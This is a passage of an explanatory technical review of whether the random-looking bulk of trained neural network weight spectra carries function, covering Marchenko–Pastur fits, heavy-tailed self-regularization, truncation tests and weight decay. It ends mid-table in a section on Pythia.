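# Does the random-looking bulk of a trained network's weights carry function?

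## What is the bulk of a weight spectrum, and what would it mean for it to carry function?

A neural network stores what it has learned in weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each with a strength called its singular value. The set of singular values is the matrix's spectrum. In many trained networks, most of the spectrum follows the curve that a matrix of random numbers would produce, and this part is called the bulk. The singular values that fall outside the curve are the outliers, and researchers usually look there for what the network learned.

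It is still disputed whether the bulk does anything for the network. The answer matters to engineers who shrink models by deleting parts of their weights, and to researchers who try to work out from the weights how a model operates. If the bulk is left over from the network's random initialization, both groups can ignore it. If it holds learned structure, deleting it may destroy abilities that a quick test would not check.

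### From weight matrix to singular components

A network layer turns one list of numbers, the activations, into another. It multiplies the incoming list x by its weight matrix W, adds a fixed offset, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of W start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the network's errors.

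Work on the spectra of language models often examines six matrices of the transformer, the design these models use. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examines all six in BERT, Pythia and Llama. Four belong to attention, the step in which each token (a word or word fragment) gathers information from the others. The query and key matrices produce vectors, and how closely these match determines how much one token draws on another. The value matrix produces the content that passes between tokens, and the attention-output matrix writes the gathered result back into the model's running activations. The other two, the up-projection and down-projection matrices, belong to the feedforward step, which treats each token separately. The up-projection maps the activations to a longer list of numbers, often four times as long, and the down-projection maps it back to the original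 length.

Let W have m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n. The singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of m terms:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sₘuₘvₘᵀ

Each term is a singular component. The right singular vector v is a direction among incoming activations, the left singular vector u is a direction among outgoing ones, and the singular value s is a non-negative number. The component multiplies the amount of x along v by s and adds the result to the output along u. The v's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the u's.

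Singular values are ordered from largest to smallest, starting with s₁, and a small component is one whose singular value ranks low. Truncation sets the smallest singular values to zero. Of all matrices with that many remaining components, the truncated one has the smallest total squared difference from the entries of W. It may not be the closest in behaviour, because a component's contribution depends on the activations as well as on s. If a layer's activations always point along the v of a component with s = 0.2, that component produces all of W's output, even if another component has s = 2.

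### The Marchenko–Pastur law

In 1967 the mathematicians Marchenko and Pastur worked out what the singular values of a large random matrix look like. Suppose the entries of W are independent, average zero, and all have variance σ². As m and n grow with their ratio fixed, the singular values fill the interval between two edges:

s₋ = σ√n (1 − √(m/n)) and s₊ = σ√n (1 + √(m/n))

Inside the interval, the Marchenko–Pastur (MP) law gives the density at s as (n/m) · √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (πσ²n·s). The shape of the distribution the entries are drawn from has little effect on the spectrum. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) reports that uniform and Gaussian initial weights give the same spectrum.

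Each row of W has n entries of variance σ², so its length is close to σ√n. If the rows were exactly orthogonal, every singular value would equal σ√n. Random rows overlap slightly by chance, which pushes some singular values above σ√n and others below it, and this roughly explains the edges of the bulk. The spread widens as more rows share the same n dimensions.

In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose entries have variance 1/1,000, σ√n and √(m/n) are both 1, so the singular values run from 0 to 2. Their density is shaped like a quarter-circle, highest at zero, and about 64 of the 1,000 values lie below 0.1. In a 1,000 by 4,000 matrix whose entries have variance 1/4,000, σ√n is 1 but √(m/n) is 0.5, so the singular values run from 0.5 to 1.5.

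A singular value of 3 is an outlier in both matrices. Values of 1.8 and 0.1 are ordinary in the square matrix but outliers in the rectangular one, where 1.8 lies above the upper edge and 0.1 lies below the lower edge. Square matrices cannot have outliers below the lower edge because that edge is zero. Real models contain both shapes. The key and value matrices of Llama 3.1 8B measure 1,024 by 4,096, almost the proportions of the rectangular example, and Staats and colleagues found outliers below the lower edge in them.

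An outlier in the spectrum can have too small an effect on individual weights to notice. In the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a component with s = 3 and evenly spread singular vectors shifts each entry by about 0.003, while the random entries vary by about 0.03. The component still stands out in the spectrum because its shifts follow one pattern across a million entries.

Training changes how widely a matrix's entries vary, so analysts have to estimate σ from the trained spectrum itself. The bulk is then whatever lies between the edges of the fitted law, and the fit can move those edges a long way. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) studied 11 transformers and estimated the noise variance from the median squared singular value, dividing it by 2 for square matrices. For the purely random 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that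 rule would put the upper edge near 1.14 instead of 2, and about 310 random singular values would count as outliers. In LLaMA-2-7B, they count about 1,519 outliers among the 4,096 singular values of an average query matrix, or 37%. A stricter fit would probably put many of those in the bulk.

### Three questions that come apart

Statistics on the finished matrix can show whether the bulk looks random. Finding out whether training shaped it requires comparing it with the starting weights. Finding out whether the network's behaviour depends on it requires an ablation, which means deleting or replacing part of the network, running it, and measuring what changes.

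We can infer little about function from a random-looking spectrum, because the spectrum contains a matrix's singular values but not its singular vectors. Rotating all the left singular vectors together leaves every singular value unchanged, but the layer then sends its output in different directions, and later layers no longer receive inputs they can use.

Weights can be useful even if training never changes them. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained transformers whose query and key matrices stayed frozen at their random starting values. On web text, these models reached a log perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 3.16, against 3.05 for fully trained ones. A variant with a fixed random attention pattern, the same for every input, reached only 4.08, which suggests that the model relies on the frozen random matrices to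 make attention respond to the text.

Training can also produce weights that look random. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, trained image classifiers on pictures with shuffled labels, so that the network could only memorise. In one layer, accuracy on the training pictures dropped sharply once they deleted more than the smallest 30% of singular values, compared with about 90% when the labels were correct. They conclude that the memorised labels are stored mainly in the middle-ranking components, even though the singular vectors there look random. Thamm and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which a student network perfectly copies a teacher with random weights. No statistical test for randomness could detect what the student learned, even though training set its weights.

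Training can change weights without the change reflecting learning. Staats and colleagues found that the attention-output matrices in Pythia stay close to their random starting values, and that most of the change comes from regularization, which pushes weights to be small.

Conversely, parts that look far from random can be dispensable. BERT's up-projection matrix has outliers at the small end of its spectrum, and their singular vectors line up with the main directions in which the activations vary. Staats and colleagues deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values from all of BERT's matrices except the embeddings, then trained the model further to answer yes-or-no questions. Its accuracy stayed within the normal variation between training runs. The extra training may have repaired the damage, because accuracy fell sharply when they made the same deletion after that training. Each test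 therefore shows only whether the network depends on those singular values at one point in its training, on one task.

### Inert, replaceable, specific

A part of a network is inert if removing it and correcting the overall scale changes no behaviour of interest. It is replaceable if the network needs something there but a fresh random draw with the same statistics works equally well. It is specific if its particular values matter, so that a random replacement fails.

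The clause about scale is needed because deleting components lowers a matrix's norm as well as its rank. In the 1,000 by 1,000 random matrix, the smaller half of the components holds about 11% of the sum of squared singular values, so deleting it shrinks the output for a typical random input by 5 to 6%. The shrinkage alone may affect later layers. Multiplying the truncated matrix by about 1.06 corrects for this.

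Whether the bulk counts as carrying function can depend on which behaviour is tested. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the lower half of the spectrum "functionally inert". Its evidence comes from four sentence-classification tasks, and on some of them removing more than 90% of the trailing components had a negligible effect. Dewage and colleagues tested broader abilities after deleting a random selection of below-edge singular values from the attention matrices of LLaMA-1-7B. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from 76.1% to 75.4%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on which guessing scores 25%, it fell from 35.2% to 29.2%. On HellaSwag alone, those components would have looked close to inert. The figures rest on a single random selection, so the size of the MMLU drop is uncertain.

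Replacement tests can show more than deletion tests. Yu and colleagues replaced the leading singular vectors of a fine-tuned BERT with those from the model before fine-tuning, and performance barely changed. Replacing them with random vectors substantially reduced performance, so the particular directions of the leading vectors matter.

Whether a random matrix can be replaced by a new draw also depends on when it is replaced. Before training, any random draw should serve equally well as the frozen query and key matrices of Dong and colleagues, because nothing else in the network has adapted to them yet. By the end of training, the other layers have adapted to one particular draw, and a new one would probably break what they learned.

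### Leftover noise or spread-out structure

On one view, the bulk is noise left over from the random starting matrix, to which training adds a limited number of strong components. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) uses the working rule that singular values inside the fitted MP range are noise and those outside it are signal. Thamm and colleagues support this view for image classifiers, where the bulk matches random-matrix predictions for both the overall distribution of singular values and the spacing between neighbouring ones. The view also fits the transformers that Staats and colleagues studied, where singular vectors inside the MP range mostly had little overlap with the main directions of the activations. Layer-selective rank reduction even improves some language models by removing small components from chosen layers.

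Some researchers write a weight matrix as noise plus signal without meaning it literally. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) uses the split to decide how much to prune and describes its assumptions as "modeling devices".

The rival view is that the bulk contains structure too spread out to be visible in the spectrum. Training produces an outlier when it concentrates its changes in one direction. If it instead makes thousands of slight changes in different directions, each may be too small to push a component above the bulk's edge, but together they may still affect what the network computes. Work on heavy-tailed self-regularization, which sorts trained matrices into phases by the shape of their spectra, also raises doubt about whether large modern networks have a bulk with a clear edge.

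Dewage and colleagues conclude that the bulk is "not purely noise". When they deleted about a third of the singular values in the attention matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, choosing only values below their edge, MMLU accuracy fell from 45.8% to 32.9%. Their low edge does not weaken this result, since a stricter fit would not turn those values into large outliers. But they did not correct for scale or try a random replacement. The result therefore shows that accuracy depends on something in that region, but not whether the particular values matter.

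Small networks seem to offer a purer case. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 until they solved unseen problems almost perfectly. When Xu kept only 64 components of each matrix's change from its starting values, the smallest model's accuracy fell from about 99% to between 67% and 3.5%. The drop was largest under strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every training step. Xu concludes that the learned algorithm is spread throughout every matrix.

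A simpler explanation is that the collapse comes from starting noise that truncation puts back into the network. Over a long run, weight decay erases the starting weights, so the change from the start contains the starting matrix with its sign reversed. Truncating the change removes part of that reversed matrix, which leaves some of the starting noise uncancelled. The spectra fit this account. Xu needed about half of the components to cover 90% of the change's squared size and 77–80% to cover 99%, close to the 51% and 77% that a purely random square matrix needs. If so, the collapse is weak evidence of how widely the algorithm is spread.

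## What does heavy-tailed self-regularization say about the bulk?

Treating the singular values inside the MP range as noise only makes sense if that range has an edge. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that most large, well-trained networks have no clear edge. In their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, they treat the bulk as noise and the outliers as signal only for small networks and for large ones that training has barely shaped, though people often summarise the theory without that restriction.

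Regularization is whatever stops a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Engineers can impose it, for instance by penalizing large weights. Martin and Mahoney argue that ordinary training provides some regularization even without any penalty, and that the shape of the weight spectrum shows how much.

### Noise plus signal

The theory concerns the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Each non-zero eigenvalue λ is a squared singular value of W, up to a factor for the size of the matrix, so the same bulk and outliers appear on a squared scale. Martin and Mahoney model a trained matrix as W ≃ W_rand + Δ_sig, where W_rand is a random matrix with independent entries and Δ_sig is the structure that training adds. Nobody can observe the two parts separately in a trained matrix, and W_rand need not equal the matrix at initialization.

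They measure how much of the spectrum the random part accounts for with the MP soft rank, λ₊/λ_max, which is the upper edge of the fitted MP law divided by the largest eigenvalue. It equals 1 for a purely random matrix. In the 1,000 by 1,000 example, with an upper edge at s = 2 and an outlier at s = 3, it is 2²/3² = 4/9, or about 0.44. When no MP law fits, they set it to zero.

The soft rank depends only on the edge and the largest eigenvalue, so it doesn't count components. The stable rank, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest, comes closer to a count. In the same example, the single outlier lowers it from 250 to about 112, although the other 999 singular values hardly change. Neither number shows which components the network uses.

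### The phases of training

Martin and Mahoney sort trained matrices into 5+1 phases, five ordinary and one pathological. Each successive phase has a lower soft rank and, on their account, more self-regularization.

| Phase | Shape of the spectrum | Reading in terms of W_rand + Δ_sig |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | An MP law fits all of it | Signal is absent or too weak to see |
| Bleeding-out | An MP law fits, apart from a small shelf just above the upper edge | Signal is starting to emerge from the noise |
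| Bulk-plus-spikes | An MP law fits the bulk, and a few outliers lie far above it | A few strong learned components stand apart from the noise |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs, and many values lie above any fitted edge | Signal is complex and only partly sits in the outliers |
| Heavy-tailed | No MP law fits, and the density falls roughly as a power law | Signal dominates, with correlations at every size |
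| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues are at or near zero | Training has over-regularized the matrix |

LeNet5, a digit-reading network from the 1990s, is their main example of bulk-plus-spikes. They retrained it to 99.25% test accuracy and examined a layer of 2,450 by 500 weights. An MP law fitted the eigenvalues up to about 3.5, a thin shelf of eigenvalues ran from there to about 5, and outliers reached almost 25. A small network with three hidden layers looked similar. Training left the bulk in one of its layers about as wide as before, with an upper edge near 3.2, and produced a largest eigenvalue of about 7.2.

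AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, looked different. An MP law captured much of the spectrum of its first fully connected layer, but the bulk faded into a long tail with no visible edge. For the second layer, even adjusting the variance and the matrix proportions together did not produce a good fit. Fitting a power law, in which the density falls as λ^(−α) and a smaller α means a heavier tail, gave exponents of 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02 for the three fully connected layers.

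They extended the fits to other pretrained image classifiers, including VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models, and to more than 80 layers of language-processing networks. More than 80% of the layers had α between 2 and 4. The main exception was Inception v3, whose two layers had α of 5.26 and 4.48 and spectra with two humps. These networks all predate today's large language models, so the 2018 survey by itself provides little evidence about current systems.

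### Why a heavy tail leaves no separate noise

In bulk-plus-spikes, the upper edge of the MP law gives a natural cutoff between signal and noise, but a power law has no such cutoff because the number of components declines smoothly as their size grows. Any threshold is therefore the analyst's choice. Martin and Mahoney (2019) say in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* that no size scale cleanly separates signal from noise in large networks, even in the theory.

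In the heavy-tailed phase, Martin and Mahoney treat the random part W_rand as small and the signal Δ_sig as large. The matrix usually keeps its full rank, so the signal extends into the small components too. Their 2018 paper warns that a layer's weights may have no good low-rank approximation, especially in a well-trained network. If so, truncating a heavy-tailed layer at any point discards learned structure. The network's accuracy might not suffer, though, since the discarded structure might make no difference to the task. Martin and Mahoney compared spectra with accuracy but did not test this by deleting components.

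Heavy-tailed self-regularization also uses random matrix theory to describe heavy-tailed layers. If a matrix has independent entries whose density falls as 1/x^(1+μ), so that extreme values are common, its eigenvalue density depends on μ. For μ below 4, the eigenvalue density of a very large matrix follows a power law with exponent 1 + μ/2. For μ above 4, it returns to the MP law, although a matrix of ordinary size can still show a tail at the edge. AlexNet's last layer has nearly the same spectrum as a random matrix of this kind with μ = 2.5. Neither a heavy-tailed spectrum nor an MP spectrum is therefore enough to show whether a matrix is structured or random.

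### What a good MP fit can hide

Martin and Mahoney write that a good MP fit implies only that any signal is too weak to show in the spectrum, not that the weight matrix is random. In the 1,000 by 1,000 example, a single learned component of strength below 1 produces no outlier, because the random part's singular values already reach 2. They also report random-like matrices in networks that had learned to generalize fairly well.

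Their evidence comes from MiniAlexNet, a scaled-down AlexNet that they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. They changed only the batch size, which is the number of training images behind each update to the weights. It ranged from 500 down to 2, and they pooled the spectra from ten training runs at each setting. The first fully connected layer, with 4,096 by 384 weights, passed through all five ordinary phases:

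- At batch sizes of 250 and above, the spectrum was random-like.
- At 100, it was bleeding out.
- At 32, it had a bulk and separate outliers.
- At smaller sizes the bulk decayed, and at 2 it was close to heavy-tailed.

Test accuracy rose as the batch size fell, except for a slight reversal at the very smallest batch sizes. The soft rank and stable rank fell together. The second fully connected layer showed four of the five phases. Rank collapse required adding an extreme penalty on the weights.

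Martin and Mahoney conclude that small batches let training extract finer correlations from the data. But the tails may be heavier at small batch sizes partly because more updates had moved the weights further from their starting values. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass makes 200 updates at a batch size of 250 and 25,000 at a batch size of 2. Martin and Mahoney kept the learning rate fixed, and the largest batches also gave lower accuracy on the training images.

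The experiment shows that training can strongly shape the spectrum, but it provides less evidence about the random-like matrices. In the large-batch networks, most of the learning may have happened in MiniAlexNet's convolutional layers and final output layer instead. We would need to ablate the random-like layer to tell whether those networks relied on weak learned structure inside it, on a random matrix that passed information along, or on neither.

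### SETOL and the effective correlation space

In *SETOL* (short for "semi-empirical theory of learning"), Martin and Hinrichs (2025) try to derive the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization from statistical physics. They take one trained layer as a fixed "teacher" and consider all "student" matrices whose spectra have the same general form. The average overlap between students and teacher gives the layer's quality, their estimate of how much the layer contributes to accuracy on new data.

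They can only evaluate this average if they restrict it to a limited number of the largest components. They call the space that these components span the effective correlation space. Its cutoff comes from a step in the calculation. Moving from the student matrices to their eigenvalues introduces an extra factor, which is the product of the retained eigenvalues raised to a power. If that product is 1, the factor disappears. The rule is therefore to keep the largest eigenvalues down to the point where their logarithms sum to zero:

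ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λₖ = 0

If a layer has eigenvalues 8, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the first six multiply to 1, so the rule keeps six components and drops two. Doubling every weight would multiply each eigenvalue by 4, which would raise the product of all eight above 1, and the rule would drop nothing. The cutoff depends on how the analyst scales the matrix, so the theory has to specify that scale in advance.

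The rule doesn't detect signal by itself either. It would keep about 73% of the components of a purely random square matrix whose eigenvalues average 1. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge that it keeps too many components early in training, while the weights are still mostly random, and they intend it for heavy-tailed layers.

The main claim of heavy-tailed self-regularization is that the components that help a network generalize concentrate in the tail of the spectrum as training improves. In the ideal case, the power-law exponent α equals 2, all of these components lie in the power-law tail, and the logarithm rule picks out the same tail. When α is above 2, as it is for most layers in large networks, some useful components remain below the start of the tail, so the theory does not imply that everything there has no function. According to the theory, learned components may also be buried in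 the bulk in layers with a bulk and a few outliers. The part of the spectrum below the tail is not the same as the MP bulk, because the power-law fit determines where the tail starts.

### The truncation test

Martin and Hinrichs tested the claim on a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its hidden layers have 300 and 100 units, and the first holds about 88% of the weights. They trained it at six learning rates, from the standard 0.01 up to 0.32, with five random starts each. They then replaced both hidden-layer matrices with truncated versions, without further training, and compared the errors of the full and truncated networks. They tried two cutoffs, the start of the fitted power-law tail and the logarithm rule.

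With the power-law cutoff, the gap in error shrank during training and was smallest at 16 times the standard learning rate, the rate that also gave the lowest test error. At that rate, the gap on training images fell to about 0.25 percentage points. With the logarithm rule, the gap on test images stayed centred on zero throughout training at every learning rate. For learning rates up to 16 times the standard, the gap on training images settled at about 0.2 percentage points, or around 120 of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

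Truncation reduced performance more on training images than on test images under both cutoffs. Martin and Hinrichs take this to mean that the discarded components helped with some training images but not with generalization. That fits the shuffled-label experiment by Staats and colleagues, in which the middle-ranking components stored much of what the network had memorised.

This is the programme's most direct evidence on function because it measures the network's performance after the components are removed. It suggests that the discarded components contribute little to recognising new digits. How strongly it suggests this depends on how many components the cutoff removes, and the logarithm rule can keep most of a matrix that is still largely random. Martin and Hinrichs also tried other cutoffs, but set them aside because they behaved in trivial or uninteresting ways. Keeping the same number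 of randomly chosen components would test whether position in the tail matters. A harder task might also reveal losses in performance that don't show up in digit recognition, as MMLU did for the attention matrices of LLaMA-1-7B.

For large networks, they compared the two cutoffs with each other. In VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and vision transformer models, the cutoffs tended to converge as α approached 2. Two LLaMA and Falcon language models of different sizes followed the same broad trend, although the cutoffs met only in LLaMA-65B. Agreement between the cutoffs doesn't show that the components below them are unused.

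### Does the exponent track quality?

Much of the theory's appeal comes from using α to judge a network's quality without test data. In the three-layer network, test error fell steadily as α in the first layer dropped towards 2. At 32 times the standard learning rate, α fell below 2 and both training and test error rose sharply. When Martin and Hinrichs trained only the first layer, test error could still fall after α dropped below 2, but more slowly. When they trained only the second layer, α fell to about 1.5 and then rose again, while test error kept improving for a while. So the best network did not always have an α of 2.

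Researchers also disagree about which values count as healthy. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 for well-regularized layers and treats layers above 4 as under-trained and nearly random. Martin and Hinrichs extend the healthy range to 6.

*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports a clear counterexample. The study replaced layer normalization, a standard step that rescales activations, with DyT, a function that keeps activations within bounds. In one comparison on 118 million tokens, 92.2% of the DyT model's layers had an exponent below 6, against 63.6% for the standard model, but the DyT model's validation loss was 27.9% worse. The spectra came from one training run per setting and the loss comparison from three, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Heavier tails can come from a constraint on training that also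 makes the model worse.

### Correlation traps

Some outliers do not reflect useful learning. Martin and Hinrichs detect one kind by shuffling the entries of a trained matrix. Shuffling keeps every weight but destroys their arrangement, so the spectrum should follow an MP law. If an eigenvalue still sits well above the upper edge, they call it a correlation trap.

A trap can come from a few unusually large weights or from a shift in the average weight. In the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an average of 0.003 instead of zero adds a component of strength 3, which shuffling can't remove because it leaves the average unchanged. In the three-layer network, a trap appeared at 32 times the standard learning rate, where accuracy fell, but not at 16 times. Martin and Hinrichs caution that they do not fully understand where traps come from and that not every trap harms generalization.

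The same shuffle can show whether a heavy tail comes from how the weights are arranged or from a few extreme values. In a VGG16 layer without a trap, the original spectrum was heavy-tailed and the shuffled one followed an MP law, so the tail must come from the arrangement. Independent random weights would not produce that arrangement, so the heavy tail is good evidence that training shaped the matrix. However, it doesn't show whether the network needs the smaller components.

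### The dispute over power laws

Thamm and colleagues question whether the tails follow a power law. They used the Hill estimator, which takes the largest values in a sample and computes an exponent from the average logarithm of their ratios to a threshold. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate should stay stable as the threshold moves through the tail. They also ran significance tests. They found no power law in most of the networks they studied.

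Martin and Hinrichs answer such findings by saying that a search will probably miss the power law unless it estimates the exponent and the start of the tail together. Their software, WeightWatcher, tries many starting points and keeps the one with the smallest gap between the fitted curve and the data. They also show a VGG19 layer in which two starting points fit almost equally well by this measure, though they consider one of the fits bad. Joint estimation can therefore leave the choice of tail uncertain.

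Martin and Mahoney (2018) compared the power law with exponential, stretched-exponential and log-normal curves. A power law or truncated power law always fitted best, but the best of these candidates could still be wrong. For AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions was 0.0527, so a standard test would reject an exact power law at the 5% level if the fitted tail held more than about 670 of the layer's 4,096 eigenvalues. For the last layer the gap was only 0.0186, which would pass that test even if the tail included all 1,000 eigenvalues.

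The exponents are also uncertain. Martin and Mahoney say their estimator works reasonably well only for α between about 1.5 and 3.5, and Martin and Hinrichs regard values above 6 as uninformative. Many layers of LLaMA-65B have exponents above 6.

The argument about the bulk depends only on the spectrum declining without a clear edge. AlexNet's second layer seems to have such a spectrum, whether or not its tail follows an exact power law. If Thamm and colleagues are right, the exponent is not a meaningful measure of quality, but there is still no obvious place to separate noise from signal in that layer.

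## Is the bulk of a trained matrix random, and where does it come from?

The MP law and the power law both describe the overall shape of a spectrum. Random matrices also have finer regularities in the gaps between neighbouring singular values and in the entries of the singular vectors. Thamm and colleagues looked for these regularities in trained image classifiers. Their main example, MLP512, has three hidden layers of 512 units and sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. It classified every training image correctly and 54.7% of new ones, so its weights contained something learned.

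### Gaps between singular values

In a random matrix, neighbouring singular values rarely lie very close together, an effect that physicists call level repulsion. To measure it, Thamm and colleagues first rescaled each spectrum so that the average gap was 1 everywhere, which removes the spectrum's overall shape. For a large random matrix, the gaps s then closely follow a formula known as the Wigner surmise:

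P(s) = (πs/2) · exp(−πs²/4)

Under this formula, about 0.8% of the gaps are smaller than 0.1, compared with about 9.5% if the singular values were independent.

They compared the observed gaps with the formula using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. Its p-value is the probability that truly random data would differ from the prediction at least as much. Their cutoff for rejecting randomness was 0.05, and no layer came close to it:

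| Network | p-value, layer 1 | p-value, layer 2 | p-value, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP512 | 0.347 | 0.401 | 0.812 |
| AlexNet | 0.670 | 0.229 | 0.160 |
| VGG16 | 0.923 | 0.312 | 0.309 |
| VGG19 | 0.376 | 0.652 | 0.557 |

The AlexNet and VGG layers in the table are the fully connected ones. Thamm and colleagues tested 22 layers, and the lowest value was 0.160. They also fitted a more general formula with a parameter β, which is 0 for independent singular values and 1 for the Wigner surmise. Most estimates were close to 1, but 18 of the 22 fell below it, including 0.83 ± 0.07 for the third layer of AlexNet. The low estimates could reflect a slight real departure from the Wigner surmise or a bias in the fitting. Fitting the same formula to random matrices of the same size would show which.

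Gaps between neighbouring singular values don't measure longer stretches of the spectrum, so Thamm and colleagues used the number variance for those. This is the variance of the number of rescaled singular values in intervals of length l, which contain l of them on average. For independent values, the variance is l. For a random matrix, it is about (2/π²)(ln(2πl) + 0.577 + 1 − π²/8), which grows very slowly. At l = 10, these predictions are 10 and 0.9. The trained layers matched the random-matrix prediction and differed little from the same layers before training.

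A matrix can pass these tests even if training has changed it greatly. Martin and Mahoney could not fit an MP law to AlexNet's second fully connected layer, but its gaps match the Wigner surmise with p = 0.229. Level repulsion appears in almost any matrix whose components mix. Thamm and colleagues found independent gaps when they tested a diagonal matrix of random numbers, in which nothing mixes. Agreement with the Wigner surmise therefore rules out special arrangements like this one, but does not show that the entries are noise.

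### Entries of the singular vectors

The singular vectors of a random matrix have no preferred direction, so the entries of a unit singular vector with m entries look like draws from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m (the Porter–Thomas distribution), or about 0.044 for m = 512. Thamm and colleagues tested each singular vector against this prediction and averaged the p-values over 15 neighbouring vectors. In MLP512, AlexNet and VGG19, most vectors were consistent with the prediction, and the p-values fell only for the largest singular values. When they altered the training of MLP512 so that its weights changed more, the vectors with the very smallest singular values also deviated from the prediction.

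Staats and colleagues improved the test in their work on image classifiers by using simulations to account for the slight dependence between a singular vector's entries, which arises because the vector has a fixed length. In the first hidden layer of MLP1024, a network similar to MLP512, the singular vectors fell outside the range expected for random vectors at singular values above 2.3, which made up 14.3% of the total. An MP law fitted to the same spectrum ended at about 2, so the singular vectors and the singular values gave nearly the same boundary.

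The vector test still has limited power. With 512 entries, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects randomness at the 5% level only if the cumulative distributions differ by at least about 0.06 at some point. It also ignores the order of the entries, so shuffling a learned singular vector would make it read from the wrong neurons without changing its p-value. A learned direction that combines many neurons in varying amounts may also have Gaussian-looking entries, as happens when a student network copies a random teacher or a classifier memorises shuffled labels.

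The tests can therefore rule out certain kinds of strong structure in a matrix, such as singular vectors concentrated on a few neurons, but they can't show that it contains no information. A network whose weights fail the tests hasn't necessarily learned well, either. Tucny, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness and signal propagation in physics-informed neural networks (PINNs)*, trained networks to solve two versions of an equation from fluid dynamics. The network that found a good solution matched the random-matrix predictions better than the one that didn't. In the fourth layer of the unsuccessful network, the weights had a kurtosis (a measure of extreme values) of 6.5, compared with 2.9 in the successful one and 3 for a Gaussian. Since the two equations also differed in difficulty, this doesn't show that randomness helped.

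### Four possible sources

A bulk can look random for at least four reasons, and they make different predictions about how the trained matrix compares with its starting values:

| Source of the bulk | Resemblance to the starting matrix | Size of the bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values that training never moved | Nearly identical | Unchanged |
| Starting values shrunk by weight decay | Same pattern, smaller | Falls by a predictable factor |
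| Noise that gradients added during training | Fades | Can grow |
| Learned structure spread over many directions | Fades | Can grow |

The image classifiers are consistent with the idea that the bulk consists of unmoved starting values. Thamm and colleagues trained MLP512 without any penalty on large weights, and the MP law fitted to its bulk had nearly the same parameters after training as before. We would expect this if most individual entries stayed where they started, but a similar width doesn't prove that they did.

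Large language models are different, because engineers nearly always train them with weight decay.

### What weight decay does to a neglected component

The usual form of weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. The optimizer also adds the gradient update. For a single input, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of an error signal on the output side and the activations on the input side. If the activations are always orthogonal to a component's right singular vector, or the errors are always orthogonal to its left one, the component receives no gradient and only decay changes it.

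Take a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay coefficient of 0.1 and 100,000 steps. Each step multiplies the neglected component by 0.99997, and the whole run multiplies it by

(1 − 0.0003 × 0.1)^100,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

The component ends at about 5% of its starting size. If every component of the 1,000 by 1,000 random matrix shrank this much, the spectrum would keep its quarter-circle shape, but its upper edge would fall from 2 to 0.1. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, which reduces the shrinkage. If the rate fell steadily to zero, the average rate would be half as large and the component would keep about 22% of its size.

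These settings are realistic. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) lists a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1 for OLMo 1 and 2, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models. If a bulk is still close to its starting size after a long run with such settings, something must have kept renewing it, because weight decay alone would have shrunk it.

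Small experiments show weight decay removing components in this way. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracked the query matrix of small transformers, including some that learned a language of balanced brackets. The matrix's three largest singular values started at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. In one run with weight decay, the largest was 1.24 after 20,000 steps and the next was below 0.001. Without decay, the gap between the top two never exceeded 0.14. With decay, the gap kept widening long after the network had learned its task, which suggests that decay was removing components the network no longer needed.

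This decay was much stronger than most language models undergo. If decay alone shrank the second singular value from 1.36 to 0.001, the product of learning rate, decay coefficient and number of steps must have been above 7, compared with 3 in the worked example.

### Checking the argument on Pythia

Pythia's developers released its weights from before and after training, so the prediction can be checked directly. Pythia did not use strong weight decay; its coefficient was 0.01. Ding puts the product of peak learning rate, decay coefficient and steps between 0.17 and 1.43 for five Pythia models. For each model, Ding also measured the scale of the entries in the attention-output matrices before and after training. Ding estimated the scale by fitting a curve to the middle 80% of the entries by magnitude, so a few huge weights cannot dominate it.

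| Pythia model (parameters) | Rate × decay × steps | Scale that neglect would leave | Measured final scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 1.43 | 24% of the start | 1.4 times the start |
| 160 million | 0.86 | 42% | 2.9 times |
| 410 million | 0.43 | 65% | 7.8 times |
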